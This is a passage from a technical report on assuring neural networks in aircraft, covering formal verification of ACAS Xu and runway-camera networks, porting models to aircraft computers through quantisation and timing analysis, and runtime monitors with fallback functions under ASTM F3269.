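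The project showed that formal methods could provide evidence for several of EASA's certification objectives, but EASA concluded that the tools' scalability and applicability needed further development, especially for models with many inputs. EASA did not recommend any particular tool, and it passed the results on to the MLEAP project for its work on robustness. Kirov and Rollini (2024) published the bearing estimator and its properties in *Benchmark* so that others could measure how well their solvers scale.

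### Every image of a runway

For ACAS Xu, engineers can write X as ranges of distances, angles and speeds. For a camera, they would have to define every combination of pixel values that looks like a runway, and no simple formula does this. If they let every pixel take any value, X includes random noise and pictures of unrelated objects, so the solver will find counterexamples that no camera on an aeroplane would produce. If they allow only small changes to stored images, X leaves out images of the runway at a different time of day or with new skid marks.

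*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* replaces the missing definition with a trained image generator. The generator takes the aeroplane's distance from the centreline, its heading and two numbers that stand for other variation, such as whether a painted dash is in view. It produces a 128-pixel image, which goes straight into the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and each input has a clear range.

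The researchers then analysed the whole taxi run:

1. They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells.
2. For each cell, a solver found the range of steering commands that the joined network could give.
3. From the aeroplane's equations of motion, they worked out which cells it could reach in the next step. At 5 metres per second and a heading of 10°, for example, it moves about 0.9 metres sideways in a second.
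4. They repeated this to find every cell from which the aeroplane could eventually leave the runway.

If the aeroplane can reach only part of a cell, the method treats the whole cell as reachable. It may therefore flag a safe starting point as unsafe, but if its assumptions hold, it never passes an unsafe one. The analysis proved that the aeroplane stays on the runway and gets close to its centre within a few seconds.

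The exaggeration grows with each step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) presents a method intended to limit it on the same taxiing problem. The method joins the steps into one larger network, so that the solver analyses two seconds of taxiing at once. Each extra step also adds two generator inputs, which makes the larger network harder to analyse.

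Both analyses assume that the generator can produce every relevant image the camera might capture. For the first, the researchers trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a single 200-metre stretch of runway. The guarantee does not cover a runway intersection like the one where TaxiNet failed, or any lighting that the training images lacked.

The researchers measured how well the generator covers its training images by using a solver to find the closest image it could produce to each one. A small distance is good evidence that the generator has learned those images, but not evidence about conditions missing from the training set. They needed this check partly because solvers could not handle the original generator, so they had to train a simpler one. One version showed signs of mode collapse, meaning it produced too little variety. Such a generator makes a proof easier but less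 useful, because the solver has fewer different images to consider.

### What current solvers can handle

Solvers have become much faster since 2017. On a multicore computer, a later exact method analyzed the ACAS Xu networks on average about 19 times as fast as Reluplex, and an approximate method was about 118 times as fast. The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares solvers on the same networks and properties with fixed time limits. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024. It uses graphics processors to compute bounds and splits neurons where the bounds are too loose.

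The ACAS Xu networks and the bearing estimator are both among the competition's benchmarks. Many of the image benchmarks test whether small pixel changes can alter a classifier's answer on a given picture. A solver that does well on them can check individual runway photographs, but this falls far short of checking every approach in an ODD. Work on aviation cameras still uses tiny images, such as the 8-by-16-pixel ones in the runway-alignment study by Paul and colleagues. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, the usual type for images, but the Reluplex success it cites is still on ACAS Xu.

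Cofer thinks developers could seek approval even at level A for a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, using formal proofs or extremely dense testing to support the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. In the simplest cases, they could round every input to a point in the training data, so that the network receives only inputs they have already checked. He does not expect large image networks to meet the objectives for approval yet. However, the small networks are often the ones aircraft need least, because a conventional alternative exists and the network only saves memory or computing time.

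Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can yet understand learned components well enough to assure them, and they call proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative. The hybrid ACAS Xu design partly addresses their concern, because engineers do not have to understand what each neuron does if a solver can compare the network with the lookup table in every box of the input space. The same approach does not work for runway images, because there is no such table for them.

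### What a proof covers

A proof covers one property of one mathematical function over one set of inputs, and any of the three can differ from what the developer needs.

A property may be true and still not matter much. A developer could prove that the brake network always warns when the right brake is hot, even though it ignores the left one. Engineers therefore have to derive the properties from the safety assessment and check that the properties together cover the dangerous outputs. They should do this before running the solver, or they may end up keeping whichever properties happen to hold.

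The input set may leave out real conditions. A proof for speeds up to 600 knots does not apply to an intruder aircraft at 650 knots, and a proof about Mach number and altitude does not help if air temperature also affects the right answer. If engineers enlarge the set, they may include impossible combinations of inputs, and the solver may return counterexamples that could never occur in flight. They can add constraints to exclude those combinations, but each constraint is another assumption that needs evidence.

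The solver can also give wrong answers, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. Running the network easily confirms a counterexample, but an answer that none exists is harder to check, so they suggested that solvers produce proofs that a separate program can verify.

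Finally, the aircraft may not run exactly the function that the solver analysed. Suppose the network scores "weak left" at 0.50001 and "strong left" at 0.50004. The system chooses the advice with the lower score, so the solver proves that the advice is "weak left". If the aircraft computer rounds both scores to 0.5000, they tie, and the advice depends on how the code breaks ties.

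## Checking the model on the aircraft computer

Developers train and test a network on one kind of computer and install it on another, so a rounding tie between "weak left" and "strong left" can appear in flight. Training usually runs on powerful graphics processors. The aircraft computer only has to run the finished network, but it has less memory, must deliver every answer on time, and needs a regulator's acceptance.

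The second joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera-based flight systems, covers moving a model from the training computer to the aircraft computer. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call these the learning and inference environments, and warn that it may be hard to establish exactly what the learning environment computes. In April 2021 TensorFlow, a common training framework, had more than 9,500 source files in C++ alone, and such frameworks often depend on drivers whose code the manufacturers keep secret. Test results from the training computer describe only how the model behaves there, so engineers still have to show that the installed model behaves the same way, or closely enough.

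### What can change on the way

Developers often export a trained network to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that lists the network's operations, their connections and the weights. Another program then turns the file into code for the aircraft. This program and the training software may handle the edges of an image differently or use different default settings. The export also has to remove functions used only in training, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons to reduce overfitting. If dropout stayed on in flight, the network could produce different outputs for the same image.

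The processing that runs before the model can change too. For example, the training software might shrink each image by averaging neighbouring pixels, while the aircraft software keeps only every fourth pixel. A distant runway less than ten pixels wide could look different in the two shrunken images. Engineers will miss this if they give both models the same shrunken image, so the comparison has to start from the raw camera image.

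Even the order of additions can change a result. Computers usually store a 32-bit number with about seven significant digits, and near 100 million the available values are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore gives 100 million after rounding, and subtracting 100 million leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Networks add up thousands of products, and different processors may add them in different orders. The differences are normally tiny, but they can change the network's choice when two options have nearly equal scores.

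A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can also change the result. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, rounding once instead of twice. The compiler's version and settings may affect whether it uses that step.

### Rounding a score across a threshold

Quantisation causes larger differences. It replaces the network's 32-bit numbers with shorter ones, often 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory and run faster on many processors. If the original values lie between α and β, an n-bit version has steps of size

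s = (β − α) ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

and each value moves to the nearest step. For values from −1.28 to 1.27 and 8 bits, s is 2.55 ÷ 255, or 0.01, so every weight is rounded to two decimal places.

Suppose the last layer of the taxiing camera's network multiplies three signals by three weights, adds the products, and gives an obstacle alert if the total is above 0.5:

| Signal | Original weight | Product | Rounded weight | Product |
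|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.464 | 0.2784 | 0.46 | 0.276 |
| 0.5 | 0.334 | 0.1670 | 0.33 | 0.165 |
| 0.3 | 0.194 | 0.0582 | 0.19 | 0.057 |
| **Total** | | **0.5036** | | **0.498** |

The original network gives the alert and the quantised one does not, although no weight has changed by more than 0.004.

Engineers can calculate which images rounding could reclassify. Rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005, so if no signal exceeds 1, the total changes by at most 0.015. Only images that originally scored between 0.485 and 0.515 can be reclassified. If 40 of 10,000 test images fall in that band, quantising this layer can reduce accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The engineers should also look at those 40 images, because if most show carts at dusk, any loss will be mainly in the conditions where the camera already performs worst.

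Static quantisation again requires representative data. Developers run sample inputs through the network to find the range of each signal, then fix the quantisation steps to cover that range. If all the samples come from dull days, sunlight on a wet taxiway may produce a signal of 1.6, which the aircraft computer would cut to 1.27. Dynamic quantisation recalculates the range for each input, which takes extra time in flight.

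Cima and colleagues recommend simulating the rounding during training, so that the network learns to work with it and the later tests apply to the rounded model. They recommend the same for pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. Pruning usually requires further training, after which the network's output may differ from the old network's on any input.

### Describing the model precisely

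Before engineers can compare the two models, they need a description of what the installed one should compute. The draft standard ED-324 calls this the machine learning model description. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose four levels of detail:

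| Level | What the description fixes | What can still change the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formulas | The number format |
| 1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it | The order of operations |
| 2 | The order of every operation, and how to approximate functions such as exponentials | Extra precision or different rounding in the processor |
| 3 | The hardware unit and rounding rule for each operation | Nothing, if the implementation follows it |

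An ordinary ONNX file does not specify all of this. For example, it can define a convolution without fixing the order of the additions inside it. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extended a similar format to describe how the network executes, including how to divide the work between processors without changing the network's meaning. It also reported that a working group would propose an aeronautical profile of ONNX, a restricted version with stricter definitions. SONNX, an ONNX profile for critical systems described in a 2026 conference paper, has the same aim. A profile would help most at levels 0 to 2. Level 3 depends on the particular processor and compiler, so a general file format cannot specify it alone.

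### Exact and approximate reproduction

Engineers can check the installed model by running it and the trained model on the same inputs and requiring every output to match to the last bit. Any mismatch counts as a fault to explain, so nobody has to argue about how much difference is safe. The check also helps find coding mistakes that have small effects on the test inputs but might have large effects on others. However, a match on 100,000 test inputs does not prove that the outputs match for all inputs. That requires a further argument that both programs carry out the same operations in the same order.

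Exact reproduction is difficult when the training framework's order of operations is undocumented. Developers could reverse-engineer the framework, but Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the work would apply to only one version. A quantised model cannot match the original bit for bit, but its installed copy can match the quantised version that developers tested.

The alternative is approximate reproduction, in which engineers allow a difference but limit the resulting loss of performance. Valot and colleagues express this as a budget. If R is the largest acceptable error and g is the part of it reserved for conversion, then:

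- the trained model's error must be at most R − g
- no output of the installed model may differ from the trained model's by more than ε, chosen so that the added error cannot exceed g

If the requirement limits the average absolute error, the allowed difference ε between the installed and trained models' outputs can equal g, the trained model's margin below that limit. Suppose a function estimates a helicopter's weight, its average error may be at most 150 kg, and the trained model's average error is 145 kg. The installed model's estimates may then differ from the trained model's by up to 5 kg on every test input and still meet the requirement.

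For mean squared error, the published formula g = ε² + 2ε × |bias|, where the bias is the average error with its sign, can underestimate the rise caused by conversion. If a model is 10 kg too high on half the inputs and 10 kg too low on the rest, its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 100. If conversion then pushes every estimate 1 kg further from the truth, the mean squared error rises to 121, but the formula allows for a rise of only 1. The formula is valid if the conversion differences are uncorrelated with the model's own errors, which engineers would have to check. Replacing the bias with the average absolute error allows for the full rise of 21 here and is safe in general.

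Cima and colleagues also mention a weaker condition, in which the two models need to agree only on average or with high probability. That condition alone seems poorly suited to safety. A converted model could match the original on 999 images in 1,000 and fail to detect the runway in the other one. Engineers would also need a new proof of any property they had proved for the original network, unless the outputs match exactly or the original proof left enough margin for the difference.

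### Testing the installed model directly

Engineers can avoid part of this argument by measuring the installed model's error against the correct answers. Cima and colleagues point out that a generalisation bound usually does not depend on how the training went. Engineers can therefore calculate it for the converted model on the aircraft computer. They would still compare the two models, mainly to find the source of any differences.

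Testing the model on the aircraft computer is slow because aircraft computers are not built to process large data sets. Replaying 300,000 three-minute approaches at normal speed would take one computer 625 days. Engineers could split the work between several computers, or run the full set on a faster machine that they have shown to produce exactly the same results as the aircraft computer.

If testers repeat only some tests on the aircraft computer, they should include inputs near decision thresholds, inputs at the edges and corners of the operational design domain (ODD), and failures found in earlier searches. They also need to repeat closed-loop tests, because the aircraft computer may take longer to produce an output. An aeroplane at 140 knots travels about 14 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a correct position can be out of date by the time the guidance system receives it.

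### A helicopter weight estimator

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact route to a real design problem. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews use a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and load. The network estimates the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, each sampled 25 times at two samples per second. The researchers assume level C and require an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight.

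The network was changed to suit the aircraft computer. The original design used exponentials, which are slow to calculate, and ReLUs, which have no upper limit and could make numbers overflow. The new version replaces both with a clamp, which keeps any value within a fixed range and changes a value outside it to the nearest limit. Inputs are scaled by the limits of each sensor. If the altitude sensor reads up to 6,000 metres, 3,000 metres always becomes 0.5, whatever the highest altitude in the training data.

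The installed model must match the trained one bit for bit and finish within 1 millisecond. It must also be numerically stable. When every input changes by the smallest possible step, the output must move by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 (empty weight) to 1 (maximum weight). For a helicopter whose empty and maximum weights differ by 2,000 kg, that limit is 2 kg. If its maximum weight is 5,000 kg, the permitted average error is 150 kg, so rounding would be a negligible part of the total error.

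The design keeps the weights in a data file separate from the code, so developers can retrain the network without changing the program. The new weights still need their own performance tests. The researchers checked the implementation on two targets with different processors and compilers, and judged it suitable for functions such as on-board alerts.

### Worst-case execution time

For a function with a deadline, engineers need to know the worst-case execution time, the longest the program could take on that computer, and not just the average. A feedforward network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, whereas ordinary software takes different paths for different inputs. Most of the uncertainty in the network's execution time therefore comes from the hardware, for example when two processor cores try to access the same memory at once.

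*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that turns a trained network into C code simple enough for this analysis. *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* reports early results, including no numerical error for two ReLU networks and a maximum error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for a 32-bit network that uses exponentials. For an output between 0.5 and 1, that is one step in the last binary digit.

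Timing is harder. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, divided an image network based on GoogLeNet between four processor cores:

| | One core | Four cores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated worst case, whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion cycles | 8% |
| Estimated worst case, part that can run in parallel | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
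| Measured, part that can run in parallel | 272 million | 186 million | 31% |

Four cores help so little because two early layers account for 83% of the estimated time and must run one after the other. Even the measured 186 million cycles would take 0.19 seconds on a processor at a billion cycles per second. If a camera takes ten images a second, the whole network has to run in 0.1 seconds per image.

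The estimates are not a safe limit for the chip in the experiment. The timing tool did not support that chip, so the researchers analysed code for a different processor. They also added a margin for memory interference instead of analysing it. In one of ten runs on the real chip, a layer that normally took about 500,000 cycles took far longer. A developer who stopped after nine runs could have missed this, so the largest measured time is not necessarily the worst case.

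### Graphics processors and other accelerators

Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second may need about 10 trillion operations per second and 100 million parameters. They found that the ordinary processors available with certification evidence were too slow for such work. Graphics processors are fast enough, but an appendix on Daedalean's experience explains why the company avoids them in flight:

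- Manufacturers treat the details of scheduling, memory sharing and known faults as trade secrets. Daedalean signed the legal agreements and still could not get enough information.
- The chips run their own hidden software. One AMD design needs about 650 kilobytes of it, which affects power management and the scheduling of work.
- Manufacturers sell chips with faulty regions switched off. Two chips sold as the same product may therefore have different timing.
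- Software libraries often try several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest, which can change the order of arithmetic.

Daedalean prefers field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the developer configures. Engineers can inspect these circuits and control how they use memory, but they have to verify both the circuits and the compiler that translates the neural network to run on them. A custom chip can be more efficient, but its initial cost is much higher.

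In the appendix, one company argues for its own choice, and most of the study dates from 2021. The company also concedes that graphics processors have an advantage for timing analysis, because their cores run the same small program on different data. It considers compliance with the multi-core guidance hard but not infeasible. Secrecy seems to be the more serious obstacle, since better analysis cannot replace information that the manufacturer withholds. In 2026, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues still described aviation as not ready for dedicated accelerators, which is partly why they worked on ordinary multi-core processors.

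### When the computer changes

Manufacturers replace graphics processors every few years, while an aircraft may fly for decades, so the computer may well change during the model's life. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to document every conversion from the training environment and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If the hardware, software platform or development tools change later, earlier approval does not carry over automatically, and the developer must analyse the impact and decide which assurance objectives to reassess.

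If the installed model is meant to reproduce the trained model's outputs exactly, engineers can rerun the comparison on the new computer. If every output matches, they have a good argument for keeping the accuracy results, but they must repeat the timing analysis. If the outputs only need to match approximately, the new computer may introduce a larger share of the allowed error. For example, if the weight estimates differ from the trained model's by up to 6 kg and the limit is 5 kg, the comparison fails, and the engineers have to measure the new installation's error against known helicopter weights.

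## Monitors and fallback functions

A model that runs on the aircraft computer exactly as it did in training will make the same mistakes, so developers often add a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs in flight and rejects or replaces outputs that seem unsafe or untrustworthy. They also need a fallback for when the monitor rejects an output, such as a simpler function, a standard manoeuvre or the pilot.

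Engineers have to screen the monitor together with the model it checks, because the dangerous errors are those the model makes and the monitor accepts. For example, if a runway detector works in fog but fails on wet concrete, a monitor that recognises every foggy image doesn't help. Engineers run both on the same test data and count how many wrong outputs and how many correct ones the monitor rejects. They choose the monitor's thresholds on separate data and repeat the count whenever they retrain the model.

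### Four kinds of check

| Check | Example for a landing aid | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the input familiar? | Image brightness is outside the range in the training data | Fog, camera noise, flight outside the ODD | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Is the model uncertain? | The detector reports a wide margin around a runway corner | Many errors on blurred or distant runways | Confident mistakes |
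| Does the output agree with another source? | The camera and satellite positions differ by 180 metres | A taxiway reported as the runway | Errors that both sources share |
| Is the resulting flight path safe? | The predicted path passes too close to a hill | Dangerous guidance, whatever its cause | Dangers that no trusted sensor or map contains |

The first check is called out-of-distribution detection. Cima and colleagues describe three ways to do it. The simplest compares known quantities, such as altitude and time of day, with the ranges in the ODD. Another measures properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast. The third uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. If the rebuilt image differs greatly from the original, the original is probably unlike the training images.

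Engineers should measure an image's properties before software adjusts it. A very dark image that software has brightened will pass a brightness check, but it may contain less information than a daylight image. For a function that looks for other aircraft, Cima and colleagues also recommend measuring each part of the image separately, since glare in one corner can hide an aeroplane while the average brightness stays normal.

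One of the safety objectives that the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022) published for autonomous systems is that they tolerate unfamiliar inputs. To do this, a system must respond safely to such inputs as well as detect them.

The second check depends on calibration. If a calibrated network gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence, about 700 of them are right. Modern networks are often poorly calibrated, although engineers can rescale the confidence scores after training. Calibration is not enough for a monitor. A detector that is right on 80% of images and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help identify the wrong 20%. And calibration on familiar images does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, where a network can be badly wrong and report a small uncertainty.

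Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, add the third check for this reason. They adapt a method that satellite receivers use to find faulty signals, with the runway's known dimensions as the other source:

1. The network predicts the four runway corners and an uncertainty for each coordinate.
2. Software calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit those corners.
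3. It works out where the corners should appear from that position.
4. If the two sets of corners differ by more than the uncertainties allow, the monitor rejects the image.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude account for six unknowns, so two coordinates' worth of information remains to reveal a mistake. (The published pseudocode rejects the images that fit well, which must be a slip, because the text describes the opposite.)

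When Valentin and colleagues shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the altered cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. They tried only this kind of error and did not publish detection or false-alarm rates. They also point out that the check fails when the errors at all the corners are perfectly correlated. For example, if the detector outlines the wrong one of two identical parallel runways, some aircraft position fits all four corners perfectly.

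The fourth check needs only a trusted prediction of where the aircraft will go and a trusted description of what it must avoid, not any information about the model.

### How many errors remain

Suppose a model errs once in 1,000 events, 60% of its errors fall on unfamiliar inputs, and a monitor catches 99% of those. In 10,000 events the model makes ten errors, six on unfamiliar inputs and four on familiar ones. The monitor catches 5.94 of the six and none of the four, so about 4.1 errors remain:

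remaining error rate = 0.001 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.99) = 0.000406

A perfect monitor of the same kind would still leave four errors. To do much better, the developer has to improve the model on familiar inputs or add a different kind of check. The result also depends heavily on the share of errors that fall on unfamiliar inputs, which is hard to estimate before the aircraft has been in service. If that share is 30% rather than 60%, about seven errors remain.

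The 99% figure overstates how much this monitor would reduce testing. Because the monitor catches only 59.4% of all errors, it would reduce the 300,000 error-free approaches needed in the earlier landing example to about 122,000, whereas a 99% catch rate would reduce them to 3,000. Flying 122,000 approaches would still take almost six years at 400 flights a week.

If the monitor also rejects 2% of correct outputs, it produces about 200 false alarms in 10,000 events and catches about six errors, so 97% of its alarms are false. If each event is an approach and each alarm makes the crew abandon the landing, they abandon about 200 good approaches. Abandoning a landing uses extra fuel and time and carries some risk. With these figures, the monitor makes flying safer only if switching to the fallback is less than about 3% as dangerous as an undetected error.

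### Monitors tested on runway images

Real monitors can be much worse than the one in this calculation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors for a small runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the detector's training data.

The first monitor checked whether the aeroplane's position and attitude were within the approach cone. The second measured the image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are), and rejected images with extreme values. The third compared signals near the end of the network with the ranges those signals had taken during correct detections in training.

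The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The percentages below follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Catching 48% of the errors is useful only if the monitor rejects a smaller share of the correct outputs, because a monitor that rejected images at random would reject both at the same rate. The first two monitors do only slightly better than random rejection. All three together reject 41% of the images, and the detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the rest.

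Some of this is due to the set-up. Scoring was strict, and an image counted as wrong if the detector reported anything extra or if its outline overlapped the true one by less than 70%. The approach-cone monitor's rejection of images from outside the cone was also correct, even if the detector found the runway, because the function is not meant to work there. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories.

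Dario and colleagues then degraded the images. With the mildest camera noise, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. The monitor of internal signals did worst under the heaviest noise, where the detector was wrong on 82% of images and the monitor caught 6% of those errors. They accept high rejection rates for degraded images because such images should be rare, but they conclude that the monitors make the function available too rarely for a safety-critical system.

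### The arrangement in ASTM F3269

Runtime assurance combines a monitor with a way of taking control. The best-known standard for it is F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, which describes four parts:

- **Complex function:** the part that developers cannot fully assure, such as a neural network.
- **Safety monitor:** a check that the aircraft stays within defined safety limits.
- **Switch:** the mechanism that takes control from the complex function when the monitor detects a problem.
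- **Recovery function:** the trusted fallback that returns the aircraft to a safe state.

Developers assure the monitor, switch and recovery function to a high level so that they can accept less assurance for the complex function. The monitor also needs trusted inputs and must keep working when the complex function fails. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of uncrewed aircraft in which the runtime assurance ran independently of the unassured autopilot, and a contingency could be started automatically or by the pilot.

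According to Cima and colleagues, an appendix to the standard treats the pilot as the complex function, while the other parts prevent the aeroplane from flying into the ground. Military jets already have such systems. The monitor needs the aeroplane's position, its climb performance and a map of the terrain, but it does not have to predict what the pilot will do.

### Switching early enough

A monitor that reacts only once the aircraft is in danger may leave the fallback too little time. If two aeroplanes are flying head-on at 100 metres per second each and the fallback is a 30° banked turn, the turn takes about 14 seconds to move one aeroplane 500 metres sideways. If the monitor also takes two seconds to confirm the danger and the aeroplane takes three to roll into the turn, the monitor has to start responding 19 seconds before the aeroplanes would meet, when they are 3.8 kilometres apart.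 A monitor that started responding when they were 500 metres apart would leave two and a half seconds.

Engineers therefore set the limit slightly before the last point from which the fallback can still succeed. The limit depends on how the fallback performs. For example, if the aeroplane turns more slowly when it is heavy, the monitor has to act sooner.

Acting sooner requires predicting further ahead, which is less accurate. An error of 2° in the other aeroplane's predicted heading moves its expected position by about 66 metres after 19 seconds and 210 metres after a minute. Allowing a wide margin for such errors produces more false alarms. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several in a row before the system acts, but waiting for ten images at ten per second adds a second, during which the two aeroplanes get 200 metres closer.

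### Collins's collision-avoidance demonstration

Cofer outlines a demonstration in which Collins Aerospace applied this arrangement to a neural network that plans how to avoid another aircraft. When a detect-and-avoid function raises an alert, the network and a backup planner each propose a new path. Collins's software predicts the other aircraft's path and the path its own aircraft would follow under each plan, then assesses the predictions and selects one of the plans.

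The demonstration included encounters from several directions, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. In another case, the system replanned to extend the period the assessment covered. The length of that period matters because a plan can keep the aircraft apart throughout it but bring them together shortly afterwards.

Cofer's slides show that engineers can build such a system, but they don't report how often it selects the right plan. A defective network is a sensible test case, though its plans may be easier to reject than a good network's occasional subtle mistakes.

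The monitor is relatively easy to specify here because the intruder's position comes from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, so the monitor does not have to find the intruder in an image. If that position is wrong, the network, the backup planner and the assessment may all be wrong, and all three miss any aircraft that does not broadcast.

### Finding other aircraft with a camera

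Cima and colleagues' main example is Daedalean's visual traffic detection system, which is meant to find aircraft that do not broadcast. The network examines one image at a time, and conventional tracking software links its detections into paths. This design keeps the network, which is the hardest part to assure, as small as possible. A distant helicopter may fill only one pixel of a 12-megapixel image, so the tracker has to work with weak and intermittent detections.

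Trackers handle noisy sensors well if the errors average zero, have a known spread and are unrelated from one image to the next. A network with a constant bias doesn't meet the first condition. A network can also fail the last condition by missing an object in several images in a row, for example when the background is snow and its training data had none. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to check the average error in separate parts of the ODD as well as across the whole ODD.

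A tracker gives more weight to detections with low estimated uncertainty, so a network that underestimates its uncertainty can pull the track away from the aircraft's true path. Developers can compare the outputs of several networks on the same image and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but networks trained on the same images may make the same mistake.

The study's hazard assessment shows how much a working monitor could be worth:

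| Event | Severity |
|---|---|
| Function lost or guidance wrong, and the system warns the crew | Minor |
| The same without a warning, and no threatening traffic | Major |
| The same without a warning, with threatening traffic | Hazardous |
| Alerts lost on an autonomous aircraft with threatening traffic, although the system reports the loss | Hazardous |

The aircraft-level targets allow a minor condition 10,000 times as often as a hazardous one. A failure that triggers a warning is rated minor because the assessment assumes that the crew will then look for traffic themselves. An autonomous aircraft has no crew to do this, so the condition stays hazardous even when the monitor works. The monitor therefore achieves little unless a fallback function can find the traffic.

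### Redundancy and common causes

Developers often add a second channel to provide the fallback or to check the first. Whether this helps depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose a neural network and a conventional image-processing program each fail once in 1,000 approaches. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same approach once in a million. But if a tenth of each channel's failures come from glare that makes both fail, they fail together about once in 10,000 approaches, 100 times as often.

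*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reviews common ways of arranging monitors and fallback functions. In one arrangement, a backup takes over when the complex function reports its own failure. This works for a computer that stops responding, but a network that misidentifies a taxiway as the runway usually cannot detect the error. An independent monitor is therefore more promising than self-diagnosis for catching wrong outputs.

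Common causes of failure can lie outside the model itself. If the monitor receives the same resized and adjusted image as the network, one fault in the software that prepares the image can cause errors in both. Fenn and colleagues note that the shared software then needs the same assurance level as the monitor. Giving the monitor a separate path from the camera avoids this problem, though both paths still depend on the same lens. It also creates a timing problem, because the monitor's check and the network's output must be matched to the same image.

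In the hybrid ACAS Xu design, the lookup table and the networks cannot back each other up because they cover different encounters. Losing either leaves some encounters without advice. Fenn and colleagues conclude that this arrangement does not justify a lower assurance level for the networks.

### Whether a trusted monitor allows an untrusted model

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) presents the strongest form of the argument for runtime assurance, that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly but the architecture keeps this behavior from affecting safety. If so, developers could leave many questions about the model unanswered.

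Fenn and colleagues describe what the usual aviation process would require. If the whole arrangement needs level A, the learned function still needs at least level C, and developers can take credit for this reduction only once in the design. The monitor must detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and no failure of the function may disable the monitor. They think isolation could satisfy the last requirement but are unsure about the others.

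The claim is most convincing when engineers can define safety in quantities that the aircraft already measures by other means. Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system, published by Cofer and co-authors in 2020, in which a network finds the centreline. The monitor stops the aeroplane if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far to one side, or if the output of a conventional vision program differs significantly from the network's. An autoencoder also checks for unfamiliar images, but its developers did not trust it enough to enforce safety with it. The satellite check needs no definition of what a centreline looks like. It works even if the network is completely wrong, as long as the aeroplane can stop safely, which may not be possible on an active runway.

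The claim is much weaker for the traffic detector. To detect that the network has missed an aircraft, a monitor has to find that aircraft itself, which is the task for which the developer chose a network. If a trusted monitor could do this as well as the network, the developer could install the monitor instead. Fenn and colleagues call this a circularity, since engineers would need assured perception to assure perception. Cima and colleagues argue that once a monitor becomes complex enough, developers will probably get a more reliable system by improving the function itself instead.

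Checking a detector's output can still be easier than producing it. The geometric test for runway corners cannot locate a runway, but it can catch some wrong outputs by rejecting impossible outlines, and it needs far simpler software. When the detector reports nothing, the test has no output to check and cannot show whether the detector missed a runway or there was none in view. Independent checks on perception are therefore likely to be better at catching false or misplaced detections than missed ones. For traffic and obstacles, missed detections are usually more dangerous. A radar could find some of the aircraft that the camera misses, and the developer could then claim credit for the range and directions that the radar covers.

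Cima and colleagues reject the claim as a general rule. They note that EASA did not recognise the 2017 edition of F3269 as an accepted way to comply with its rules, and they argue that adding such a system should not lower the assurance level of the network, its tracker and its out-of-distribution monitor. They leave open whether developers might earn some credit for it in future. They add that even a perfect monitor guarantees only that the system detects failures, not that failures are rare. Detection may be enough for an advisory function, but a landing aid meant to replace satellite navigation has to keep working when the satellite signal fails.

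## Deciding whether the function may be integrated

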